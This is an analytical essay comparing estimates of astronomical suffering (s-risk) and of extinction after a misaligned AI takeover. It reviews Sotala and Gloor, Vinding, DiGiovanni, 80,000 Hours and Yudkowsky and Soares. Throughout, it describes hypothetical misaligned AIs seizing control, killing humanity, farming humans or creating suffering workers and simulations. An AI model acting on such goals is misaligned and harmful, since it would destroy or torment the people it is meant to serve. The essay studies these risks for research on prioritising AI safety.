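Sotala and Gloor then consider suffering that a superintelligence might cause, such as that of workers that learn from something like pain. Evolution's reliance on pain suggests that pain may be the simplest way to guide behaviour, and such workers might not have happiness to balance it. To explain why, Sotala and Gloor draw on the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson's hypothesis that negative emotions prompt specific responses, such as fear creating an urge to escape, while positive emotions such as joy encourage play, which builds skills and friendships. An AI running a command economy would need workers to respond to trouble in fixed ways, but would have little use for workers who built up resources of their own. It might therefore create a population with many negative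 emotions and almost no positive ones. How likely this is depends partly on how simple a mind can be and still suffer, which Sotala and Gloor treat as unresolved.

To show that s-risks are about as probable as extinction, they would also need a probability for extinction, and they don't give one. For AI takeover, the best defence of their claim is probably that both outcomes have the same cause. An AI that is indifferent to humans has no reason to spare them or to avoid creating suffering. But astronomical suffering also requires that the AI have a use for sentient minds, that those minds suffer severely, and that there be astronomically many of them.

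If each step has a 50% chance (an invented figure), the chance of astronomical suffering given takeover is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%. That is half of Greenblatt's 25% estimate for extinction, so it would be fair to call the two "comparable". If each step has a 20% chance, the chance of astronomical suffering is 0.8%, about one thirtieth of the extinction estimate. Sotala and Gloor give reasons to think each step is possible, but those reasons don't support 50% over 20%.

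The case for a high probability is also strongest for the suffering outcomes that are least clearly worse than extinction, so a claim that combines probability and severity may mix different kinds of outcome. Carl Shulman pointed out that future civilisations might build matter optimised for pleasure or for suffering. If the two are equally efficient to produce, even a weak general preference for pleasure could leave far more happiness than suffering overall. Sotala and Gloor accept that this could make net suffering outcomes, in which suffering exceeds happiness, unlikely. They add that optimised suffering, created for instance to extort others, makes *astronomical* suffering outcomes more likely, but these can occur in a mostly happy universe and many people would not consider them worse than extinction.

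Shulman's argument is less reassuring after a takeover. Sotala and Gloor note that it doesn't hold if a single uncompassionate power stops anyone from creating optimised happiness, and a misaligned AI with complete control could be such a power.

Other routes to an s-risk in their paper don't involve a takeover. The creators of a superintelligence might tell it to give every living person a planet or a galaxy, with no rules about what happens there, and some owners would use theirs for cruelty. An AI that faithfully followed classical utilitarianism, which aims for the greatest balance of happiness over suffering, might choose machines that suffer to colonise space, because they were quicker to develop. By one of Bostrom's estimates, 10^14 potential lives are lost with each second of delay. These scenarios raise the overall chance of an s-risk but not the chance given takeover. Together,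 the arguments support the claim that the chance of an s-risk is "not negligible" much better than the claim that it is "comparable to extinction".

Kaj Sotala himself was more cautious in a 2018 Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Astronomical Future Suffering and Superintelligence with Kaj Sotala*. When the host, Lucas Perry, asked how likely suffering risks were relative to existential risks, Sotala said it was impossible to give any probability estimates, but that a suffering risk seemed plausible, with "a reasonable probability". Earlier in the interview, he had said that some colleagues at the Foundational Research Institute (later renamed the Center on Long-Term Risk) felt that extreme suffering might be even more probable than extinction, though this depended on a lot of assumptions.

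One such assumption is about which minds can suffer. Sotala leans towards the view that a mind can feel pain without suffering. His example was pain asymbolia, a condition that sometimes follows brain injury, in which people recognise pain but don't mind it. If an AI's workers were like this, pain could give them a useful signal without making them suffer. Brian Tomasik has suggested that any negative feedback might involve some suffering, in which case it would be hard for an AI to run a large economy without creating at least mild suffering on a huge scale. The two could therefore disagree about the probability of an s-risk even if they agreed about which machines an AI would build. Sotala told the Future of Life Institute that his more optimistic view was mostly intuition, and that he wasn't sure he had rigorous philosophical reasons for it.

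### Gloor's odds

Gloor (2018) wrote *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems* for people whose main moral concern is preventing bad outcomes. He guesses that a realistic astronomical paradise, in which happy lives fill many galaxies and happiness is near-maximal but some suffering remains, is about 40 times less likely than the whole range of outcomes in which space colonisation leads to much less happiness. If every future with space colonisation belongs to one of these two groups, the chance of such a paradise given colonisation is 1/41, or about 2.4%.

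His own reasoning gave odds of about a hundred to one, but he lowered them to 40 to one to account for more optimistic people. He also listed developments that might raise his estimate, perhaps to a 10% chance of some kind of utopia given colonisation. These included many countries outlawing factory farming within a couple of decades and a breakthrough that made most AI safety researchers substantially more optimistic.

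The other 97.6% includes futures that are mostly happy but well short of the maximum, and futures with little happiness or suffering, so it is not an estimate of s-risk. For the worst cases, Gloor describes a vast population in which 90% of beings suffer at medium intensity, the other 10% suffer strongly or unbearably, and there is little or no happiness. He thinks outcomes this bad or worse are "very rare", because most futures with a lot of suffering would also contain some happiness.

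When a reader asked in the comments whether anyone had assigned even rough probabilities to the different outcomes, Gloor replied that he knew of no principled attempt. He thought very good outcomes were a lot more likely than very bad ones, because a future civilisation would want to bring about the good ones, whereas things would have to go wrong "in very specific ways" to produce a very bad one. He considered it reasonable to treat moderately good and moderately bad outcomes as similarly likely. Gloor co-wrote the claim that s-risks are comparable to extinction, yet his point about very bad outcomes is one a sceptic could easily have made.

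If the "very good" outcomes in Gloor's reply are the near-utopias in his essay, his two judgements together imply that the chance of a very bad outcome given space colonisation is below 2.4%, and probably well below it. This limit may not hold after an AI takeover. He expects good outcomes to be more common partly because whoever controls the future will want them, and a misaligned AI might not. His other reason still applies to an indifferent AI, which would have no particular reason to create a world with a great deal of suffering and little else.

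He is much less reassuring about futures that mix happiness and suffering, which can still count as s-risks. He thinks it "pretty likely" that some futures will contain both s-risk scenarios and a lot of happiness, and he expects a future run by uncompassionate AI to contain, on average, vast amounts of happiness and suffering. So he can, without contradiction, regard s-risks in the broad sense as fairly common and torment-level outcomes as very rare.

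Gloor also distinguishes between causes of extinction. If a pandemic or nuclear war killed everyone, nobody from Earth would colonise space, and most s-risks would disappear. A misaligned AI that killed everyone would probably still colonise space for its own purposes, which would leave most of the risk in place. The chances of extinction and of astronomical suffering could therefore both be high after an AI takeover.

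### Vinding's objection

Magnus Vinding's *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2018) responds to another essay by Gloor, who argued that people who want to reduce suffering should focus on AI because most of the future's expected suffering lies in futures where superintelligent AI colonises space. Vinding also wants to reduce suffering, but he considers it "extremely unlikely" that a single machine would take over the world in pursuit of its own goals.

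He thinks much of the idea's appeal comes from the ambiguity of the word "intelligence". It can mean cognitive ability or the ability to achieve goals in general, which also depends on energy supplies, machines and the rest of the economy. A system could greatly exceed humans in the first sense without doing so in the second. He notes that most machines and energy technologies already run at 15–40% of their maximum physical efficiency, so nobody can double that efficiency more than a couple of times. He also asks why one system should outperform everyone else's, including software built specifically to stop it. AlphaZero was a clear advance in chess, but it won only 28 of its 100 games against the chess program Stockfish and drew the other 72.

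Vinding then discusses Gloor's list of ways in which colonisation by AI could cause astronomical suffering, such as sentient workers, simulations of evolution and wars between civilisations. He says that human-led colonisation could cause all of them too and is significantly more likely to happen. He adds that many of the worst scenarios might come from rivalry between the United States and China continuing in space.

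This is an objection to giving AI priority, and it mostly concerns the probability of takeover. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there is a 1% chance of takeover, with a 10% chance of astronomical suffering if it happens, and a 30% chance of colonisation led by humans, with a 1% chance of astronomical suffering. The risk of astronomical suffering is then 0.1% from takeover and 0.3% from human colonisation. Humans account for three quarters of the total, and Vinding would be right that AI doesn't deserve most of the attention. But the chance of astronomical suffering given takeover is still 10%. Someone could accept nearly everything he says about takeover and still think it would be likely to result in suffering.

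Gloor wrote that an AI seeking resources and its own survival would probably cause human extinction. Vinding objects that neither Gloor nor the papers he cites support this claim. If extinction after takeover is less likely than people assume, but suffering is as likely as they assume, the ratio of suffering to extinction is higher.

Vinding's doubts about takeover itself have held up less well. He was writing when a program that played board games was a leading example of AI progress, well before estimates such as Shlegeris's 35% for takeover within ten years. His question about why one system should overpower all the others is still a good one, because several AI systems could be extremely capable without any being far ahead. But his argument against a single dominant machine doesn't rule out takeover by a group of AIs.

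### The ranking in the beginner's guide

By 2023 the Center on Long-Term Risk had published a much clearer comparison. In his beginner's guide, DiGiovanni writes that the worst s-risks "seem much less likely" than human extinction, though he doesn't say by how much. He mentions two general reasons to expect s-risks to be very improbable: there is no direct empirical evidence for them, and most intelligent agents have reasons to shape the future towards goals other than more suffering.

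The first reason barely distinguishes s-risks from extinction, since AI has never caused human extinction either. The second is more useful, but it is mainly evidence against suffering that somebody creates on purpose. DiGiovanni's historical comparison is factory farming, which grew from killing at least 10 billion land animals a year in 1970 to about 70 billion in 2020. Farmers wanted cheap meat and did not need to want the animals to suffer. He argues that better technology could similarly let powerful agents settle space and cause far more suffering as a side effect.

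The guide is consistent with Sotala and Gloor's use of "comparable" in 2017, because DiGiovanni ranks only the worst s-risks, while their claim covers all s-risks, including those in mostly happy futures.

| Source | Event | Judgement | Type of claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center on Long-Term Risk (2016) | At least one scenario of astronomical suffering | "May be fairly high" | Plausibility |
| Sotala and Gloor (2017) | S-risks in general | Comparable to extinction | Ranking, with arguments for plausibility |
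| Future of Life Institute interview with Sotala (2018) | S-risks caused by superintelligence | "Reasonable probability" | Plausibility |
| Gloor (2018) | Near-utopia, given space colonisation | About 2.4% (derived) | Number |
| Gloor (reply to a comment) | Very bad outcomes | A lot less likely than very good ones | Ranking |
| Vinding (2018) | Space colonisation by a rogue AI | Less likely than colonisation led by humans | Ranking |
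| DiGiovanni (2023) | The worst s-risks | Much less likely than extinction | Ranking |

Unlike Greenblatt's extinction estimate, none of these judgements has a deadline, and most cover the entire long-term future.

### Why the numbers have mattered so little

The case for working on s-risks has depended much more on how bad they would be and how few people work on them than on a high probability. Gloor illustrates the argument from severity with two hypothetical probabilities: a 10% chance that the world continues indefinitely as it is today, and a 10% chance of astronomical suffering. For someone who wants to reduce suffering, he argues, cutting the chance of astronomical suffering by one percentage point would do vastly more good than replacing the entire 10% chance of a world like today's with a 10% chance of paradise.

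If the astronomical future contains a million times as much suffering as the ordinary one, a researcher could be wrong about the probability of astronomical suffering by a factor of a thousand and still choose the same work. Turning all the ordinary futures, which have a 10% probability, into paradise would prevent 0.10 × 1 = 0.1 units of expected suffering. Cutting the probability of astronomical suffering by one percentage point would prevent 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000 units. A cut of just one in ten million would prevent as much suffering as turning all the ordinary futures into paradise.

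In his reply about probabilities, Gloor similarly thinks that disagreements about priorities rarely depend on how likely these outcomes are. He thinks people who focus on suffering would act on a very low probability, while people who weigh happiness and suffering equally would require quite a high one. He still thought it would be interesting to study the probabilities systematically.

In another reply, he roughly estimated that extreme suffering would have to count about 100 times as much as extreme happiness, or perhaps 1,000 times to be conservative, before preventing it became the priority. Below that, he thinks preventing extinction and securing a very good future should come first, because the opportunity to create happiness is so much larger. So he addresses his argument for prioritising s-risks mainly to people with particular moral views, and he doesn't expect the future to be bad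 enough to persuade everyone else.

The other main argument is that s-risks are neglected. The Center on Long-Term Risk subtitled its 2016 essay "A Neglected Priority" and described itself as the only organisation focused mainly on s-risks. If hardly anyone works on a problem, the easiest and most valuable projects are probably still available. When Perry asked Sotala whether his institute had taken up the subject because it was neglected, Sotala said that neglect was "definitely a factor", though the decision hadn't necessarily come from an explicit calculation. DiGiovanni makes the same argument immediately after ranking the worst s-risks far below extinction. Neglect affects how much one more researcher could achieve but is no evidence that the outcome is likely, so the existence of the field is little indication of how probable its members think s-risks are.

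Some risks are too improbable to prioritize, however severe the outcome. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Sotala said that a very implausible risk might not be the best use of resources, even if the outcome would be very bad. Perry then imagined a stranger who demands a million dollars and threatens to simulate 10^40 suffering minds if he doesn't get it. Almost nobody would pay. DiGiovanni likewise writes that the argument for focusing on the worst outcomes assumes they are not so unlikely as to be practically irrelevant. Most of the arguments since 2016 have been for that assumption, which is much weaker than the claim that these outcomes are as likely as extinction.

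## Why do others put suffering outcomes far below extinction?

Several writers outside the s-risk field agree with DiGiovanni that the worst suffering outcomes are much less likely than extinction, though they rarely say how much less. In its profile of s-risks, 80,000 Hours guesses that the likelihood of outcomes worse than human extinction is "very low, much lower than risks of human extinction". Partly for this reason, it concentrates on preventing extinction.

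### The 80,000 Hours judgement

The guess has no number or deadline, doesn't assume an AI takeover, and covers causes other than AI. The profile's first example of an outcome worse than extinction is a permanent totalitarian dictatorship, which humans could run themselves.

Because the guess covers every cause, it limits how likely such an outcome could be given takeover. Suppose "very low" meant 0.1% (an invented figure) and takeover had a 35% chance. The chance given takeover would then be at most 0.001 / 0.35, or about 0.3%, which assumes that takeovers account for the entire 0.1%. If takeover had a 5% chance, the limit would be 2%. As with Vinding's objection, the overall chance can be low even if the chance given takeover is much higher.

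80,000 Hours gives two tentative reasons for thinking suffering outcomes have a low probability. There may be strong incentives to prevent them, and agents in general seem to seek happiness and avoid suffering. It also gives reasons for concern. If humans survive, technology will probably keep advancing until they settle space, where both good and bad futures could be astronomically large. More advanced technology also lets anyone with a motive to cause suffering cause more of it. There are also precedents, including slavery and factory farming.

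The two reassuring reasons are much weaker after a takeover, as is Gloor's point that whoever controls the future will want good outcomes. An AI might avoid what is bad for itself without minding what is bad for others, much as farmers avoid pain themselves while keeping hens in cages.

80,000 Hours describes its profile of s-risks as "exploratory". It estimates that fewer than 50 people worldwide work explicitly on reducing these risks, and says this neglect makes their likelihood hard to judge. Most AI safety researchers concentrate on extinction, but if hardly anyone has studied suffering outcomes, that focus is weak evidence about how likely those outcomes are.

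80,000 Hours appears not to have changed this judgement since September 2022, two months before the release of ChatGPT. Its archive lists the s-risks profile only under that month, and it normally adds an "Updated" entry when it revises a profile, as it did for catastrophic pandemics in May 2026. It could still have made a small edit without marking it.

80,000 Hours has changed its list of problems more than the profile itself. According to the *S-risk* entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, 80,000 Hours rated s-risks a "potential highest priority area" in 2022. *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025) describes a move from separate categories to a more unified ranking, with more space for problems related to AI. The menu on the 80,000 Hours site now lists s-risks under "emerging priorities", beside gradual disempowerment and the moral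 status of digital minds. The new category doesn't imply that the estimated probability has changed, since 80,000 Hours also considers how large, solvable and neglected a problem is.

### Goals that have nothing to do with humans

The main argument for a low ratio of suffering outcomes to extinction after a takeover is that an AI could get almost anything it might want more easily without humans. On this argument, it would kill them as a side effect of gathering energy and materials, and would have no reason to keep anyone alive to suffer.

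Yudkowsky and Soares defend this view in the online supplement to their 2025 book. Its *Resources for Chapter 5* identifies two central claims: humans are not the most efficient solution to almost any problem, and an AI is unlikely to care about them even a little. If both are true, an AI would have no motive to keep humans as tools or for their own sake.

*Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, another page of the supplement, argues for the first claim. In chess, a human and an AI working together play better than a human alone but worse than the AI alone. A superintelligence also wouldn't need human advice for its variety, because it could design AI minds that were far more diverse than humans and used much less energy.

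The most detailed example in *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution* is an AI that values symmetry. Humans have two matching halves and make a lot of car wheels, but the AI could rearrange the same atoms into something more symmetrical. Even if it had a peculiar idea of symmetry that ranked humans very highly, it would do better by cloning the most symmetrical person or engineering improved humans. It would also store them using as few resources as possible, so "probably they wind up in farms".

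Yudkowsky and Soares think suffering is unlikely mainly because they think human survival is unlikely. If an AI did have a use for humans, they would expect it to treat them badly, as people have treated chickens. Farm executives who cared mainly about the number of eggs put hens in terrible conditions because that was the cheapest way to get eggs, and breeders produced birds with breasts so heavy that some can't walk.

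They also doubt that such farms would last. Startups are already trying to make beef without cows, and people who were better at rearranging atoms would keep far fewer cattle. A superintelligence would presumably replace human livestock much sooner. This is a good reason to expect any farming of humans to be brief, though it could still be terrible for the people farmed.

The chance of torment for human survivors is the chance that humans survive multiplied by the chance of torment if they do. Yudkowsky and Soares are pessimistic about both, while Greenblatt's estimate implies a 75% chance that some humans survive a takeover. With invented figures for everything else, two very different views can give the same result:

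- 2% survive, and half of those futures are torment: 0.02 × 0.50 = 1%
- 75% survive, and one in 75 of those futures is torment: 0.75 × 0.0133 = 1%

The ratio of torment to extinction still differs between the two views, even though torment has a 1% chance on both. On the first view, extinction has a 98% chance, so torment is about 1/98 as likely. On the second, extinction has a 25% chance, so torment is 1/25 as likely. Pessimists about survival get a low ratio partly because they think extinction is so probable.

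Suffering could also occur after human extinction, in minds that the AI creates. In *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that a superintelligence would not necessarily be conscious. They don't expect even a conscious one to want to fill the universe with flourishing minds, so they think the galaxies it reshaped would probably be "empty and lifeless places".

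Soares describes one such future in a 2023 parable reprinted on that page. An AI burns every human for fuel, captures other stars and fills galaxy after galaxy with puppet shows. The puppets are vaguely human-shaped and perform strange, exaggerated dances that satisfy drives the AI picked up in training. Neither the puppets nor the AI feels anything. An AI's goals could therefore be shaped heavily by human data without leading it to create anyone who suffers.

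This part of the argument is less secure than the part about human survival, because an AI with no feelings could still create the suffering workers and simulations that Sotala and Gloor describe. Those minds need not be human, so the claim that humans are inefficient is no reason to think an AI wouldn't create them.

### The one probability Soares gives

The supplement gives no probability for fates worse than death, but Soares gave estimates in 2022 that he described as off the cuff. He sorted long-run futures into seven groups, from "strong utopia" to "strong dystopia", and estimated the chance of each under four conditions, one of which was that humans build a misaligned superintelligence. He assigned strong dystopia approximately 0% under all four, which he defined as more than zero but less than 0.5%.

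Soares expects a misaligned superintelligence to kill everyone by default. If extinction is close to certain, a chance below 0.5% makes a strong dystopia less than about one two-hundredth as likely as extinction. But by "strong dystopia" he means a future about as bad as physically possible, the kind that might result if something were actively trying to make the world as bad as it could by human standards. He calls anything less bad, but still worse than an empty universe, a "weak dystopia". Most torment-level outcomes would be weak dystopias, so the limit of one two-hundredth doesn't apply to them.

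Weak and strong dystopias can have quite different probabilities. For a future in which humans never build superintelligence and no aliens interfere, Soares gave odds of 10 : 50 : 2 : 5 : 5 : 1 across the six groups above strong dystopia. A weak dystopia therefore has a 1/73 chance (about 1.4%), while a strong dystopia stays near zero. These odds don't apply to a takeover, but they show that quoting only his figure for strong dystopia would be misleading.

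He also thought there was about a 90% chance that, out of hundreds of unrelated superintelligent AIs, fewer than 1% would be conscious. He thought human consciousness depends on accidents of evolutionary history that training an AI is unlikely to repeat. This doubt about AI consciousness is probably an important reason for his low estimates. Tomasik would presumably reject it, because he thinks a much wider range of systems can suffer.

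### A prior below 10^-60

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue from the number of possible outcomes. In *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, they write that an AI could do a million other things instead of building a flourishing human civilisation. A similar argument seems to make outcomes with suffering humans unlikely too. But counting outcomes gives a probability only if we also know how likely each one is.

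A post on the forum LessWrong about suffering among people now alive tried to estimate the probability of such outcomes with a complexity prior. A prior is a probability assigned before looking at the evidence, and a complexity prior gives less probability to hypotheses that take longer to describe. In the usual version, a hypothesis whose shortest description as a computer program is K bits long gets a probability of about 2^-K, so each additional bit halves the probability.

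The post suggests that a scenario in which an AI simulates sentient minds might need more than 200 bits, and that even this is probably too low. At exactly 200 bits, the prior is 2^-200, or about 6 × 10^-61, which is low enough to matter even for astronomical outcomes. Bostrom estimated that the far future could contain 10^58 simulated centuries of human life. If all of them were spent in agony, the expected suffering at this prior would be about 0.006 centuries, or roughly seven months for one person.

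The result depends heavily on the number of bits. At 180 bits instead of 200, the prior is about a million times higher and the expected suffering is around 650,000 years. Nobody has measured the length of the shortest description, and no general method exists for computing it. The author didn't treat the calculation as decisive, and listed reasons the risk might be much higher than such a prior implies.

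One problem is that very specific events happen all the time. A shuffled deck of 52 cards can be in about 8 × 10^67 orders, so specifying one takes about 226 bits. By the same reasoning, any particular order has a probability below 10^-60, yet every shuffle produces one. The relevant probability is that of the whole class of outcomes. For example, the probability that a shuffle puts an ace on top is one in thirteen. Similarly, there may be a huge number of ways for an AI to cause severe suffering, and their probabilities have to be added together.

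The calculation also leaves out extinction. A future in which an AI kills everyone and covers the galaxies with some particular molecule also takes many bits to describe. If the shortest description of a suffering scenario were 210 bits long and that of an extinction scenario 200 bits, suffering would be 2^-10, or about one thousandth, as likely. If the descriptions were equally long, the two scenarios would be equally likely. Both priors would be tiny in either case, so the ratio between them can't be inferred from the 10^-60 alone.

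Most importantly, developers train AI systems on human writing and reward them for performing tasks for people, so an AI's goals aren't drawn at random from all possible goals. When current systems fail, they usually pursue something that went along with reward in training. Training on human data also gives an AI detailed concepts of humans and their feelings. A goal that refers to one of these concepts might take only a few additional bits to specify, even if describing a human from scratch would take billions.

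An older argument that simple, meaningless goals are the most likely comes from Bostrom, who argued in 2014 that they would be easier for humans to code and for an AI to learn, so a programmer in a hurry might choose one. Developers today don't code an AI's goals by hand, so the point about ease of coding is now much weaker.

None of this makes it likely that an AI's goals would involve people who can suffer. A reader commented on the same post that developers would try to give AI systems goals involving humans. The author asked why a failed attempt should lead to conscious humans and not to "molecular smiley faces", meaning tiny copies of something that accompanied human happiness in training. Soares's puppet shows illustrate the same possibility. Training on human data is a good reason to reject a probability of 10^-60, but it isn't enough to determine what the probability should be.

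Assigning a 50% probability to an AI's goals involving humans, because they either do or don't, would be just as arbitrary. Dividing goals into those about humans, animals, machines and everything else would lower that probability to 25% by the same method.

According to a footnote in If Anyone Builds It, an AI that absorbed preferences from all the concepts in its training data would care about Hell roughly as much as Heaven, unless something biased it towards things humans speak well of. Yudkowsky and Soares consider absorbing preferences this way a human quirk, and mostly don't expect AIs to do it. But a reader who finds it plausible has a reason to expect more suffering than the argument from indifferent goals suggests.

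### Is suffering simpler than happiness?

If simple outcomes are more likely, the probability of a suffering outcome depends heavily on how simple suffering is. In another footnote, 80,000 Hours notes that widespread extreme suffering seems bad on many worldviews, whereas a flourishing future may require more complex things, such as justice or beauty as well as happiness. It credits DiGiovanni with discussing the idea that what makes a future bad (disvalue) is less complex than what makes it good (value).

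Many people think the most valuable things are complicated mixtures of meaning, friendship, happiness and love. They also tend to assume that good things can be about as good as bad things are bad, and give this as a reason for not focusing on s-risks. In a 2024 EA Forum post, Chi argued that if value is complex but disvalue isn't, these people should give s-risks more weight than they do. Chi added that this argument alone doesn't mean anyone should make s-risks their main focus.

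The argument is plausible as a comparison between very bad and very good futures. Constant pain may be enough to make a life terrible, so an AI with somewhat distorted goals would be more likely to accidentally create a terrible life than a good one. If simple minds can suffer, an AI could also create more of them with the same resources.

A universe without minds is simpler to produce than one with suffering, and nearly every goal that doesn't require minds would be compatible with it. Even if suffering were a thousand times easier to produce than flourishing, it could still be a thousand times harder to produce than a universe without minds. The simplicity of suffering therefore supports a higher ratio of suffering to extinction only if the AI has some reason to create or keep minds. If it does, that simplicity makes it more likely that those minds will fare badly.

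### Survival without flourishing

The essay *AI Doomers Should Raise Hell* makes a related argument about people who are already alive. It argues that "keep humans alive" is a much simpler target than "ensure human flourishing". An AI could fulfil the first command and leave everyone in an unbearable existence, and the essay calls the range of futures in which humans survive without flourishing "vast". It urges campaigners to ask powerful people for their "P(suffering)" as well as their p(doom), on the theory that leaders have grown used to warnings of death.

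A large range of possible futures can still have a small total probability, so this argument has the same weakness as counting the million things an AI might do instead of helping humans. Much of the range is also fairly mild, including comfortable zoos, boredom and neglect, which most people would prefer to extinction. The essay itself accepts that suffering is less likely than extinction, and gives no figure for P(suffering).

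*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that a superintelligence's only long-run constraints are the available matter, the speed of light and the accelerating expansion of the universe. If it decided to keep humanity at all, it could do so as well as the resources it set aside allowed. On this view, poor living conditions would not result from a lack of skill, as they sometimes do when humans try to look after wild animals.

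Whether that skill would help people depends on why the AI kept them. An AI that wanted humans to have what they want could use it to give them excellent lives, but the symmetry-loving AI would use it to pack them more tightly into farms. People therefore disagree about survivors' prospects mostly because they disagree about the AI's motives, and the gap can be large. In the earlier example, both views put the chance of torment after takeover at 1%, but a survivor's chance of it would be 50% on the first view and about 1.3% on the second.

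*AI Doomers Should Raise Hell* uses this difference to make a stranger argument for people who accept "quantum immortality", the idea that a person's experience always continues in some branch of the universe where they survive. The essay argues that such people can't expect to experience extinction, so if they also expect an AI takeover in most branches, they should mainly expect torture, captivity or life as a powerless outcast. Quantum immortality is highly contested. Without it, the chance of torment among survivors has to be multiplied by the chance of surviving.

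### A request for numbers

In 2025, a LessWrong user asked how likely s-risks from unaligned AI are relative to extinction. They wanted to know whether most experts considered extinction far more likely and whether anyone had published even rough probabilities.

A respondent said that there was no consensus, but that a common view held s-risks to be very unlikely compared with either extinction or successful alignment. The respondent traced this view to an older picture of AI as a system that maximises one fixed goal, where severe suffering seemed to require a sign flip in the goal and almost any other failure led to extinction. Under more recent views of AI, the respondent thought, severe suffering could come about in several more plausible ways. For example, an AI might be curious about humans and take as much interest in their suffering as in their joy.

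The respondent was particularly worried about a superintelligence that faithfully obeys a sadistic human. That might be as bad as any of the outcomes in this literature, but it would not count towards the ratio, because an AI doing what its controller wanted would not have taken over. The questioner then asked for even an intuitive order of magnitude, such as one in a thousand or one in a million, but the respondent didn't give one.

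## How much of the estimated risk comes from suffering being useful to an AI?

S-risk researchers seem never to have estimated what percentage of the risk comes from suffering being useful to an AI, but two judgements give some idea of it. In 2016, Lukas Gloor argued that an AI outside human control would cause suffering mainly through what it built as a means to other ends. Dawn Drescher, an effective altruist who considers s-risks from AI a top priority, later put the chance of an s-risk at 0.1–10% and attributed nearly all of that to conflict between AI systems. Both attribute most of the risk to instrumental causes, though Gloor gives no numbers and Drescher doesn't assume a takeover.

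### Gloor's case for side effects

Gloor (2016), in *Suffering-focused AI safety*, sorts bad outcomes by how far the developers succeeded. A controlled AI does what its developers wanted, but they wanted something bad. In a near miss, careful developers make a mistake. An uncontrolled AI has goals that nobody intended, and Gloor thinks these would probably not directly involve sentient beings unless the developers had modelled the AI on the brain. Any suffering would then come from what the AI built or did while pursuing its goals, such as worker programs, scientific simulations, machinery for colonising space, or wars with other expanding AIs.

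By this reasoning, nearly all the risk from uncontrolled AI comes through the instrumental route. The share may be lower for takeover as a whole, because a near miss can also end in takeover, and Gloor thinks near misses may produce more suffering than uncontrolled AI. As an invented example, suppose that 95 of every 100 takeovers involve uncontrolled AI, with a 4% chance of astronomical suffering, and the other five are near misses, with a 40% chance. Uncontrolled AI would then account for 3.8 expected cases of astronomical suffering and near misses for 2, so the instrumental share would be about two thirds. The share would also fall if training gave AIs goals about people more often than Gloor expected in 2016.

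### Simulations run for information

An AI with almost any goal could benefit from predicting how people or alien civilisations will behave. DiGiovanni argues in his beginner's guide that very detailed simulations would improve these predictions, so many different civilisations would have a reason to run them. An AI that simulated the evolution of intelligent life would also simulate generations of animals dying of hunger, disease and predation. Gloor imagines planet-sized computers running many such simulations.

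The value-driven route, by contrast, requires the AI to have a particular kind of goal. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of misaligned AIs had such a goal and 90% could learn something from detailed simulations. The value-driven route could then add at most 1 percentage point to the chance of astronomical suffering given takeover, and simulations could add at most 90. The real contribution of simulations must be below that limit, because useful simulations need not contain vast numbers of severely suffering minds. Neither Gloor nor DiGiovanni estimates how often they would.

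Gloor thinks an AI might run few simulations, because they would take up matter and energy that it could use for its goal directly. A paperclip maximiser's goal has no upper limit, so it would run a simulation only if it expected the results to gain it more paperclips than those resources would otherwise make.

Gloor contrasts the maximiser with a "paperclip protector", an AI that cares only about keeping one paperclip safe. He credits the idea to Carl Shulman. The protector would still want to control a lot of space for security, but it would have almost no other use for the resources there, so it could spend most of them studying possible threats. An AI that cared only about its own reward signal would be in a similar position. Gloor wrote soon after DeepMind had some striking successes with reinforcement learning, and he thought the first superintelligence might well be of this type. On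 this argument, an AI with a modest goal could cause more suffering than one with an insatiable goal. But Gloor adds that a protector may be easier to bargain with. Maximisers might offer it something in return for help with their own projects, and its spare resources would then go into making paperclips.

Competing uses for an AI's resources limit the amount of suffering more than they limit the probability of an s-risk. Sotala and Gloor cite estimates that one star could support 10^25 minds and that humanity could eventually colonise tens of millions of galaxies. Ten million galaxies with a hundred billion stars each contain 10^18 stars. A maximiser that used only a trillionth of them for simulations would use a million stars, enough for 10^31 minds. If those minds suffered severely, their suffering would easily be an s-risk under the 2017 definition.

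The maximiser's 10^31 suffering minds might not count as an s-risk under the Center on Long-Term Risk's later definition, which compares an event with the suffering a forecaster already expects. If one takeover in a thousand produced a protector, and it filled a tenth of its stars with suffering minds, there would be 10^42 of them, or 10^39 after multiplying by the one-in-a-thousand chance. That is a hundred million times the maximiser's 10^31. A forecaster who accepted these invented figures would expect nearly all the suffering to come from the rare AIs with resources to spare.

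Simulated minds might also not last long. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom suggests that an AI would discard them once it had learned what it could from them. An AI studying human psychology has a limited number of questions to answer, so the suffering could be brief even if it was intense. But Bostrom also argues that a reasonable AI would never be certain it had achieved its goal, so it would always have some reason to keep checking. A paperclip protector could keep simulating possible attackers until its energy ran out. A maximiser would have the same doubts but a better use for the hardware, so Bostrom's suggestion that an AI would discard simulated minds is more reassuring for maximisers than for protectors.

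It is also uncertain whether useful simulations need to contain anyone who suffers. Traffic engineers predict jams without modelling how drivers feel, and a superintelligence might predict human behaviour, or even evolution, from similarly coarse models. DiGiovanni answers that leaving out the suffering could make a simulation less accurate, or could take time and effort that an indifferent AI wouldn't spend. Greater intelligence could make detailed simulations either more or less common. An AI that can infer a lot from little evidence needs fewer of them, but an AI with abundant computing power has less reason to leave out detail.

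An AI could run these simulations after killing everyone, so the simulations could raise the ratio of s-risk to extinction without making life worse for people who survive a takeover.

### Workers that suffer

The risk from worker programs depends largely on how easy it is to design digital workers that suffer little or not at all, and on how well they would perform. DiGiovanni writes that if designing them is very easy, an s-risk from this cause is unlikely by default. If it is difficult, some agents may not bother. Gloor says it is unclear whether workers would perform best if they sometimes suffered. The philosopher David Pearce has proposed minds that run on "gradients of bliss", which would be motivated by moving from less pleasure to more and would never need to feel pain. If such minds worked just as well, the AI would gain nothing by making its workers suffer.

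Whether suffering workers are the most efficient kind would have much the same answer for every indifferent AI. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that they are. If they are, nearly every indifferent AI with a large workforce would cause astronomical suffering, and otherwise almost none would. The forecaster would report a 20% chance given takeover, but a better theory of minds could move that number close to zero or 100%, even if nobody learned anything new about AI goals.

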